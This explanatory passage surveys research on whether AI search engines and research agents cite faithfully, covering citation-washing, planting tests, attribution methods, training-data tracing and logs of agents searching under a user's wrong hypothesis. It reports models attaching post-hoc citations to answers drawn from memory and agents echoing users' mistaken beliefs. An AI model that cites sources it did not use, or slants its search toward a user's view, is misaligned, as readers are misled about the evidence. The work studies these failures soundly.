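The most common form of citation-washing is probably a link to a real page that does not support the claim. The page looks right, and only careful reading reveals that the claim isn't there. A correct but unfaithful citation can also create unearned trust, though the cited page does at least support the claim.

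Invented web addresses are much easier to catch than real pages that don't support the text. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, most of them now old. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. When Rao and colleagues let three models check their own links with a small program, dead links fell below 1%. But the program can't check whether a live page supports the sentence beside it.

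Systems can also list sources they never use. In the DeepTRACE audit, YouChat's agent listed 57 sources per answer and left about two-thirds of them uncited. A long list looks like thorough research, and readers may take every entry as support for the answer. Auditors need to see the pages a system rejected, but the system could list those separately from the pages it cites.

The remaining form is to present a weak page as an authority. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages, one kind that may deserve less trust. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 73% of these. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated.

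AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's cited sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. Most of these pages came from sites that the engines rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites, including Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. One of the larger suppliers was a self-described "AI-powered research tool."

The 16% is probably an underestimate for the pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos could read. Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the AI-generated pages were wrong, and a careful publisher can use AI to produce accurate text. But readers can't tell which pages are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged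 pages and found no notice that AI had helped to write them.

A page of this kind can also make a claim appear to have more evidence than it does. If an AI-generated article restates a claim from an older page, and an AI search engine cites both, the reader sees two sources for what is only one piece of evidence. Both citations are still correct in the sense that each page supports the statement.

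### The precedent in human research

Scientists produced the same effect long before AI search engines existed. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied the belief that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the English-language papers on the subject from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and mapped how they cited one another. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

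Greenberg identified three ways in which citations had given the belief more authority than the data did. In citation bias, authors cited papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened or refuted it. In amplification, papers with no data on the question repeated the claim and cited other papers, so the supporting literature grew without new evidence. Invention includes "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone", as when one author suggests that something may be true and a later author cites the suggestion as a finding.

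Other fields have similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes the citations in 51 follow-up studies as a "frenzy of mutual citation" among authors who shared the same belief. Only two studies in the network cited an article that questioned whether the operation worked. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two familiar claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water, through networks of hundreds and thousands of documents. It follows each chain of citations to the end and counts how many stop at a document that states the claim without a source or doesn't make the claim at all.

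These cases show that experts writing for other experts also cite badly, so they set a more realistic standard for AI systems than perfection. They also show that a citation can be correct even when the claim lacks a sound basis. If a research agent cites one of the papers that merely repeated the belief about beta amyloid, the citation is correct because the paper does make the claim. A reader who opens it will find a peer-reviewed article, with its own references, that makes the same claim as the agent. To discover the problem, the reader would have to follow the references back to the original data and also find the critical papers that nobody cited.

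AI systems could speed up each of Greenberg's distortions. Smoothing resembles invention because it turns a conditional result into a firm one, and AI-generated pages can amplify a claim with very little effort. If another system later cites a smoothed report, the original conditions may be lost permanently.

### How often readers check

Most people who see an AI summary don't open its sources. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that the study covered nearly 69,000 searches. When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in about 1%. When no summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result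 in 15% of visits.

The 1% rate may understate how often people verify claims that matter to them, because many searches concern trivial facts, and some readers already know the answer or check it on a site they trust. People using a research agent for work may well be more careful than people glancing at a Google summary. But the rate is too low for ordinary use to expose many errors. If one of an answer's ten links is wrong and readers open one link at random in 1% of visits, they will open the wrong one about once in 1,000 visits.

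People checked citations more often, though still rarely, in an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). The 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Some groups got links from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got random links found for other people's questions. Participants checked the citations in 9.77% of the answers that had any. Holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as checking, even if they didn't read the page, so this figure is generous.

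Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. When participants checked the random citations, their trust in the answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, which is not a significant difference. This is encouraging for the accountability view because it suggests that even a glance at the address can remove unearned trust, but participants skipped this check nine times out of ten.

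Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They used real responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about public policy, and randomly varied their presentation. Adding reference links increased people's trust in a response and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer evaluating the response than people who saw the same kind of response without links, so the links encouraged some scrutiny as well as trust.

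The two experiments tested different kinds of bad citation, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. A random link from another person's question may have an obviously unrelated address, whereas an invented reference can look entirely plausible. Neither experiment tested a working page on the right topic that lacks the specific claim, a failure that Onweller and colleagues found often. Readers would presumably find it harder to spot than a random link, because they would have to read the page.

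The results are mixed on contested questions. In Li and Aral's experiment, links significantly increased trust on only three of the nine topics: whether AI will replace jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and policies to fight inflation. The effect wasn't significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may already hold firm views on those subjects, so links may do little to change how they judge an answer. The effect could also have been too small to detect on a single topic. Either way, the overall result doesn't show that links increase trust in answers on every political topic.

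Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. They attribute this to people's tendency to word political questions to fit what they already believe, so that the chatbot's answer seems to confirm it. They also found that participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Because participants chose when to check, the experiment can't show whether checking caused their doubt or resulted from it. If doubt came first, readers will be least likely to open the links when an answer agrees with them, and a slanted answer to a slanted question could go unchecked.

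## Whether the cited page shaped the answer

A correct citation does not show whether the model got the statement from the cited page. On a contested question, every citation might be correct even if the sources played no part in the conclusion. Researchers test for this by changing the documents a model reads and seeing how the answer and its citations change.

### The conditions for a faithful citation

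Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one that the system retrieved as context for the answer.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

A log of what the model read would settle the first condition. The second, citation correctness, is the only one a reader can check by clicking the link. The third is harder to check because the sentence and its link can look the same whether the model used the page or its memory, as in the earlier Berlin example.

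Under this definition, a model that cites faithfully should change its statement or fall back on other evidence if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should too. Failing either test is a sign of unfaithful citation, but passing both would not prove that a model cites faithfully.

### The planting test and the 57% figure

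Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), from a cited statement in the model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that statement. Finally, they asked the question again with the altered passage.

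A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage is not evidence about which penguin is the largest. If the citation moves to that passage, the model has probably matched the words without regard to their meaning. How often this happened depended heavily on where the researchers planted the phrase:

| Passage that received the phrase | Runs in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
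| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The often-repeated figure of "up to 57%" is the rate at which a planted phrase attracted a citation in the second of these variants, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It covers only runs in which the model repeated the original statement, which it did in 63% to 70% of cases.

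Wallat and colleagues blur this when they summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and applies the figure to "current attributed RAG systems" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved documents). It also claims that the models produced these answers from memory. But Wallat and colleagues' experiment covered one model, Command R+, and did not test where its answers came from. The model could have read the right passage, answered from it, and then attached the wrong citation.

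### A control for the planted words

Editing a passage can change a model's citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, in which they ran the same test without the planted words and subtracted the result:

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

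Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Command R+ has 104 billion. Qwen received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with one citation. The researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage. Their main measure counts a citation as moved only if the sentence that best matches the original now cites the altered passage.

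In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger passage was still there.

The control matters more in some variants than in others. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, removing the words restored the original prompt. They had set the model to give the same output for the same prompt, so it would again leave the passage uncited. The control rate was therefore zero, and the raw rate needed no correction. When they added a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate. Models cited that passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

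The third variant uses a passage that the model has already cited for a different sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the raw rate is between 79% and 90%, but the control rate is 100% because the researchers chose passages that the model had cited. Subtracting the control gives a negative rate on all four datasets, so the high raw rate reflects how they selected the passages and is not evidence of unfaithfulness. The stricter count, which considers only the matching sentence, shows an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

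The main results come from the variant with an uncited retrieved passage. The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
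| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the first three datasets, which draw on Wikipedia, about one in eight of Qwen's citations moved. The rate was lower for RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains this.

These rates are far below 57%, even though the variant is nearly the same. The control is zero here, so it can't explain the gap. Counting only answers that repeat the original words would narrow it, but would raise 14% to about 23% at most, since the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers without any planting. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the model, the choice of words and the prompt. Cohere's prompt has Command R+ write an answer without citations and then a second version with them, which may encourage it to treat citing as a separate task.

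Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that when a citation moves to the altered passage, the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are there. This is plausible in the Joker example, where a summary of an episode about the Joker ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" and looks rather like a cut-off statement of the answer. Nobody has checked the moved citations by hand to see how often this applies. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the model had ignored the original source.

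### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search were trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an agent's output and rewards it if it passes. For these three agents, the main reward was for a final answer that matched a reference answer. Since all three started from the same Qwen model, Khan and Bhuyan could ask whether learning to answer correctly had also improved citation.

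They found that none of the agents had a significantly lower rate than Qwen on any dataset, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3 percentage points. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed. The result makes sense because the reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is right.

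The comparison was somewhat artificial, though. These agents had learned to search repeatedly, but in the test they received five fixed passages and could not search for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for Qwen, possibly because it would normally have searched again.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined agents of this kind as they searched. A language model judged whether the agent's reasoning after each search properly used the results. On questions that require several documents, Search-R1 scored 0.56 out of 1 and ReSearch at most 0.59. When the researchers added rewards for faithful steps, the score rose by about 14% over Search-R1, and the answers also became more accurate. The judge only compares texts, so it can't prove that a document caused a thought, but the result suggests that developers can train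 for faithfulness without sacrificing accuracy.

The planting results for Qwen and its agents come from 7-billion-parameter models answering factual questions from five short passages. A commercial research agent may read dozens of long pages, and contested questions rarely have four-word answers. Researchers could run the same test on such agents, but they should not apply these rates to them.

### Changing what the page says

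In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the first prediction, that a faithful citation depends on what the document says. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on parametric memory if it repeated the original.

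Models often repeated the passages' claims even when they were absurd. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of them. But when the passages gave a false date of 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, the same model answered with the original date, 1037, and still cited two passages that gave a different one.

Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result came from the model's memory. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of the six. Abbas and colleagues think larger models may rely on memory even more, but they did not test any.

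These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory in 8.5% of cases when the date was only two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the model disregards its sources.

In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer included the false date from the passages, the date from the model's memory, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. These answers were more useful than ones that either followed the passages or ignored them. A reader would also learn more from them than from a citation alone, because they reveal a conflict between the documents and the model's memory.

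Citations were almost no help in distinguishing claims that came from a model's memory from claims that came from the passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a statement did not separate the two groups either.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this failure to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use. But in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the remembered dates and the checker missed it, so the result also reflects a weak checker. A careful human reader would have noticed many of these contradictions.

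The findings are fairly reassuring about simple facts. Even the model that relied most on memory followed the altered passages in about 84% of clear cases. But the planting test shows that citations can be wrong even when the answer comes from the documents.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation from inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which components affected whether the model began a citation. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", an important early signal was that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

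A 20% increase in the strength of the components that promoted citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. This suggests that the model's process for deciding whether to cite is partly separate from its process for answering, which would explain how four planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts. The method also identifies important components without showing how they connect.

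### Measuring each document's influence

Each planting or substitution test gives a yes-or-no result for one statement. To measure how much each document contributed, researchers usually remove documents and see how the probability of the original statement changes. A model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, so someone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce the same statement from a different set of documents.

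The simplest method removes one document at a time and takes the difference:

Influence of a document = P(statement | all documents) − P(statement | all documents except this one)

Measuring a document's influence by removing it fails when documents repeat each other. Suppose a model reads two copies of the same news agency report, A and B, on different websites. It writes a certain statement with probability 0.9 if it has either copy or both, and 0.2 if it has neither. Removing A leaves the probability at 0.9, so A scores 0, and B scores 0 for the same reason, even though the report raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

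Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every order in which the documents could arrive. In each order, a document receives credit for the change it makes when it joins those already there. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes:

| Order of arrival | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
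| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full increase due to the documents. The starting 0.2 is the probability that the model would have written the statement without either document, because of its training or the question's wording. A chart that divided 100% of the credit among the sources would hide this 0.2.

Shapley values can also obscure a report's influence by dividing it among copies. With ten copies of the report, each would score only 0.07. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because a payment scheme based on such scores would reward original work over copies. But an auditor who looked only for high scores could overlook the report even if its ten copies together had produced the whole effect. Grouping the copies before scoring them would solve the problem.

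Redundant documents and documents that the model needs together can also get the same Shapley values. Suppose A and B are different documents, and the probability is 0.9 with both but 0.2 with either one alone. Their Shapley values are again 0.35 each. Removing one document at a time distinguishes the two cases, because each document here scores 0.7, while redundant documents score 0. But the scores of 0.7 add up to 1.4, twice the actual increase. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) identifies redundant and complementary documents as a serious difficulty for all such methods. An auditor should probably report both kinds of score.

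*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits the documents into parts, usually sentences, and estimates each part's influence statistically. In each of many runs, it deletes about half of the parts at random and records how likely the model is to produce its original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which parts were present, and uses each part's weight as its influence score. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 runs were enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

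A linear model assumes that the effects of different sentences add up, which is untrue for duplicates. ContextCite works with log-odds, a rescaled form of probability. In the two-copy example, the best linear fit on that scale predicts probabilities of about 0.38 with neither copy, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both, while the true values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn of this weakness and suggest setting aside a few of the random deletions to check how well the linear model predicts them.

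### What these methods cost and how well they work

Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible subset of the documents, so the number of runs doubles with each document added. Ten documents need 1,024 runs, and 30 need more than a billion. Approximations run only a sample of the subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses ten runs per document as a rule of thumb, or 100 for ten documents. ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original response. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove documents one at a time by substituting a smaller model, but the scores then match the original model's behaviour less closely.

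Some of the largest reductions in computation come from measuring how well each source supports the answer instead of whether it shaped the answer. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) break an answer into key points, use a language model to rate how well each source supports each point, and calculate Shapley values from these ratings without rerunning the search model. On one dataset with six sources per question, the method closely matched human judgements of which sources were relevant and used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required.

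Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to divide payments fairly among publishers, and how much a page supports the answer may be a reasonable basis for that. But MaxShapley would credit a page for supporting "Berlin" even if the model had answered from memory. It therefore measures citation correctness in finer detail but doesn't establish faithfulness.

The full calculation used for comparison also has problems, because it relies on a language model to grade the answer produced from each subset of sources. In one example, two answers that meant the same thing to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

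The accuracy of removal methods depends on the task. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from a passage, it scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models.

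These results are compatible because removing a page and altering it measure different things. If a model already knows when the first iPhone came out, removing a page with the correct date may change nothing, so the page's influence score is close to zero. Yet the same model may follow the page if it gives a different date. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce without any documents, and for 191 of them it followed the altered passage anyway. To find out whether evidence could have changed a conclusion, an auditor should alter the evidence instead of just removing it.

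The best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested compares the model's predictions with and without the documents at the exact token in dispute. It scored 0.79 on average, which was too low for practical use. When they used it to flag claims a model had made from memory, more than half of the flags were wrong for every model. The detector mainly detects what a model already knows, which does not reliably show what it used. It also needs token probabilities, which Abbas and colleagues note the leading closed models do not expose.

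### Training data as an uncited source

The part of the probability not attributed to any document comes largely from the model's training data. Errors and slants in these texts can affect an answer, like those in any other source, but a search system cites only pages it has retrieved. On a contested question, training could determine which terms the model uses or which objections it mentions, and the links would not show this. Wallat and colleagues argue that when a model answers from memory, it should either cite itself or leave out the citation. That would tell readers that the statement did not come from a retrieved page, but not which training texts influenced it.

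*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a response that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models with open training data, and searches trillions of tokens in about 4.5 seconds on average.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a simplified version of the procedure. For each position in the response, the program finds the longest sequence starting there that occurs in the training data. It then estimates how rare each sequence is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps only the rarest, since common phrases match many documents by chance. For a response of 450 tokens, it would keep 23 sequences and retrieve up to ten documents for each.

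A match shows that the model was trained on those words, so it may have learned them there. But the same words or idea may occur in thousands of other documents, so a match does not show that this one caused the statement. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, so it can misleadingly highlight a passage that never appears as a whole in the training data.

The absence of a match proves even less, because the tool misses paraphrases. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in a piece of code. Each new name broke up the matching text, and for longer pieces the true source no longer ranked first. An argument that a model learned from many articles and rephrased would be at least as hard to trace. If a model's developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can't run such a search at all.

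*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Such judgements are closer to contested questions than dates or names are. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning before the judgement, 12% were in its explanation, and about 1% were in the judgement itself. That last share may be low simply because the judgement was the shortest part, but it still leaves almost nothing to trace in the part of the answer where bias would matter most.

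## What a list of sources leaves out

A list of sources doesn't show how training data influenced the answer. It also omits the documents the system could have cited but didn't. Measuring selection bias requires comparing the sources the system chose with those that were available, and the list includes only the chosen ones.

### Selection ratios

An auditor who knows the pool can calculate a selection ratio for any group of documents, such as the studies that favour a policy:

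Selection ratio = (group's share of the cited sources) ÷ (group's share of the evidence pool)

A ratio of 1 means that the system cited the group in proportion to its presence in the pool. A higher ratio means that the group is over-represented. The ratio is the product of three others, one for each stage:

- Returned ratio = share of the returned documents ÷ share of the pool
- Opened ratio = share of the opened documents ÷ share of the returned documents
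- Cited ratio = share of the cited documents ÷ share of the opened documents

In the evenly split literature of twenty studies described earlier, the ratios are as follows:

| Stage | Favourable studies' share | Ratio for favourable studies | Ratio for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 50% | | |
| Returned | 70% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Opened | 80% | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Cited | 75% | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Overall | | 1.50 | 0.50 |

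In the literature that leans 15 to 5, every one of these ratios is 1, although the agent cites the same four studies.

The ratio's maximum depends on the size of the group. A group that makes up half the pool can't score above 2, and one that makes up three-quarters can't score above 1.33, so auditors shouldn't compare ratios for groups of very different sizes. Four citations are far too few for a reliable ratio, so an auditor would have to combine many questions. But combining them can hide a bias. If an agent always favours the view implied in the question, and half the questions imply each view, its overall ratio will be 1. The auditor would need to group documents by whether they agree with the view implied in the question, as well as by which side they support.

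The same calculation works for publishers, languages or political outlets, though people also dispute the right baseline for political outlets. Experimenters can fill in the first row of the table if they build the pool themselves, but nobody can fill it in for the open web.

### Search in a pool of known documents

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services logged every step that ten models from five developers took while searching 1,000 small document collections. A program invented the people, events and dates in the documents, so that the models could not answer from memory, and labelled each document by the answer it supported. Each search returned the titles and short excerpts of up to three documents, and the model could use another step to open one in full.

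One experiment changed only the order of the first page of results. A typical question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Putting the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and by 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. The increases for seven other models fell between these. Claude Fable 5 failed to respond so often that even the direction of its effect is uncertain.

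When the agents received all five relevant documents in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-Next, whose wrong answers rose by 7.5 points.

This comparison doesn't show that searching in itself makes a model more sensitive to order, because the agents that searched were allowed only three steps and so had less evidence. An agent that ran one search and opened two documents could see one document for each name, with no sign that most of the relevant documents named Ashdown. It may then have used the order of the results to break the tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 took exactly these steps in one logged run and sensibly reported that its sources conflicted. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs, which helps explain why order affected it least. Still, a research agent on the open web is more like the agent with three steps than the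 one that received all the evidence, since it reads only a small part of what exists.

In the logs, the models also reached the same wrong answer in different ways. When the document for the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document for the right answer in 58 runs and never gave the wrong name in those runs. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. MiniMax opened a document for the right answer in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

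Earlier steps in a search can also affect what an agent finds. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten previous steps that pursued a dead end, then checked whether the agents went on to find the documents that led to the answer. Qwen3-Next found them in every run without a record, in 87% of runs after an equally long record of neutral searches, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models also changed course less often after the dead end than after the neutral record, by 3.6 to 17.4 points. Describing the recorded work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. A reader of the final answer would see none of these earlier steps.

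### Missed evidence and misjudged evidence

To test the effect of a wrong initial hypothesis, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, express some doubt and ask the agent to check. Each collection contained three documents supporting each of two possible authors of a work. Firsthand records from the time supported the right author, and later records supported the wrong one. The table shows what happened to the counter-evidence (the documents supporting the right author). Each arrow runs from the result without a hypothesis to the result with a wrong one.

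| Model | Loss of accuracy | Runs that returned counter-evidence | Runs that opened it | Wrong name given after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
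| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of its missing responses.

Luna rarely found the counter-evidence. When the user suggested the wrong author, 79% of Luna's queries contained that author's name, up from 14%, and 84% of its searches returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one. The few times it opened counter-evidence, it usually answered correctly. Qwen3-Next still received counter-evidence in most runs but opened it less than half as often as before. Haiku found and opened the counter-evidence as often as before but was still more likely to give the wrong name.

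*Failing to Falsify* (2026) also distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. An auditor needs different evidence to detect each. To catch Luna's failure, the auditor would compare the returned documents with the pool. Qwen3-Next's returned documents would look only mildly skewed, and most of the problem would appear in the record of which documents it opened. Haiku's selection ratios might all be close to 1. Xiao and Yu did not ask for citations, but if Haiku had cited everything it opened, its list would often have included sources for both authors. To find Haiku's error, the auditor would have to compare its answer with the documents.

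The distinction also explains why opening more counter-evidence did not always help. Xiao and Yu told six models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Luna opened counter-evidence 34 points more often and became 30 points more accurate, as expected of a model whose main problem was finding it. GLM-5's accuracy also rose by 30 points, but it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction probably changed how it judged documents it was already opening. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. Xiao and Yu do not explain the decline, but a model that often gives the wrong name after opening counter-evidence has less to gain from opening more.

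A different instruction told the agent to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen, and this raised Luna's accuracy by only 16.5 points. An agent that has seen just one candidate can follow this instruction without looking for others. Both tests were exploratory and covered only some of the models.

The documents were so short that an agent could often get the answer from the nine-word excerpts in the search results without opening a document. On a real page, an important qualification may be thirty paragraphs down, so opening the page would matter more and misreading it would be easier.

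The search tool also matched keywords, so a query with the wrong author's name returned documents about that author. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from repetition of the user's words. Every question also had one right answer, which many contested questions lack. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to commercial research agents, although those agents have the same separate stages.

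### How the wording of a question changes the sources

People often do what Luna did. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies using Google, ChatGPT, Bing's AI search and systems of their own. They found that people's beliefs influence their search terms, and that search systems interpret those terms narrowly, which limits how much searching changes people's minds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". According to Scientific American, generally fewer than 10% of participants chose such terms knowingly. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches did little, but Leung and Urminsky found that giving them broader results could encourage them to update their beliefs.

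An AI search engine could supply this breadth, since it writes its own queries. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent while it answered questions between March and July 2026. They ran 80 questions 20 times each on the fast "Instant" versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. In the runs where they could see the queries, neither version ever searched for the user's exact words.

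Rewriting can also narrow a search. When the question was in Chinese, these two versions searched only in English in 67% and 70% of runs. The GPT-5.2 version had nearly always searched in both languages. An English-only search could easily miss local evidence, as in the congestion charge example. A reader who saw only English sources would not know whether good sources existed in Chinese.

Different sources can lead to similar answers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews for matching questions in Chinese and English. Google displayed mostly different websites in the two languages, but its answers were fairly similar in meaning.

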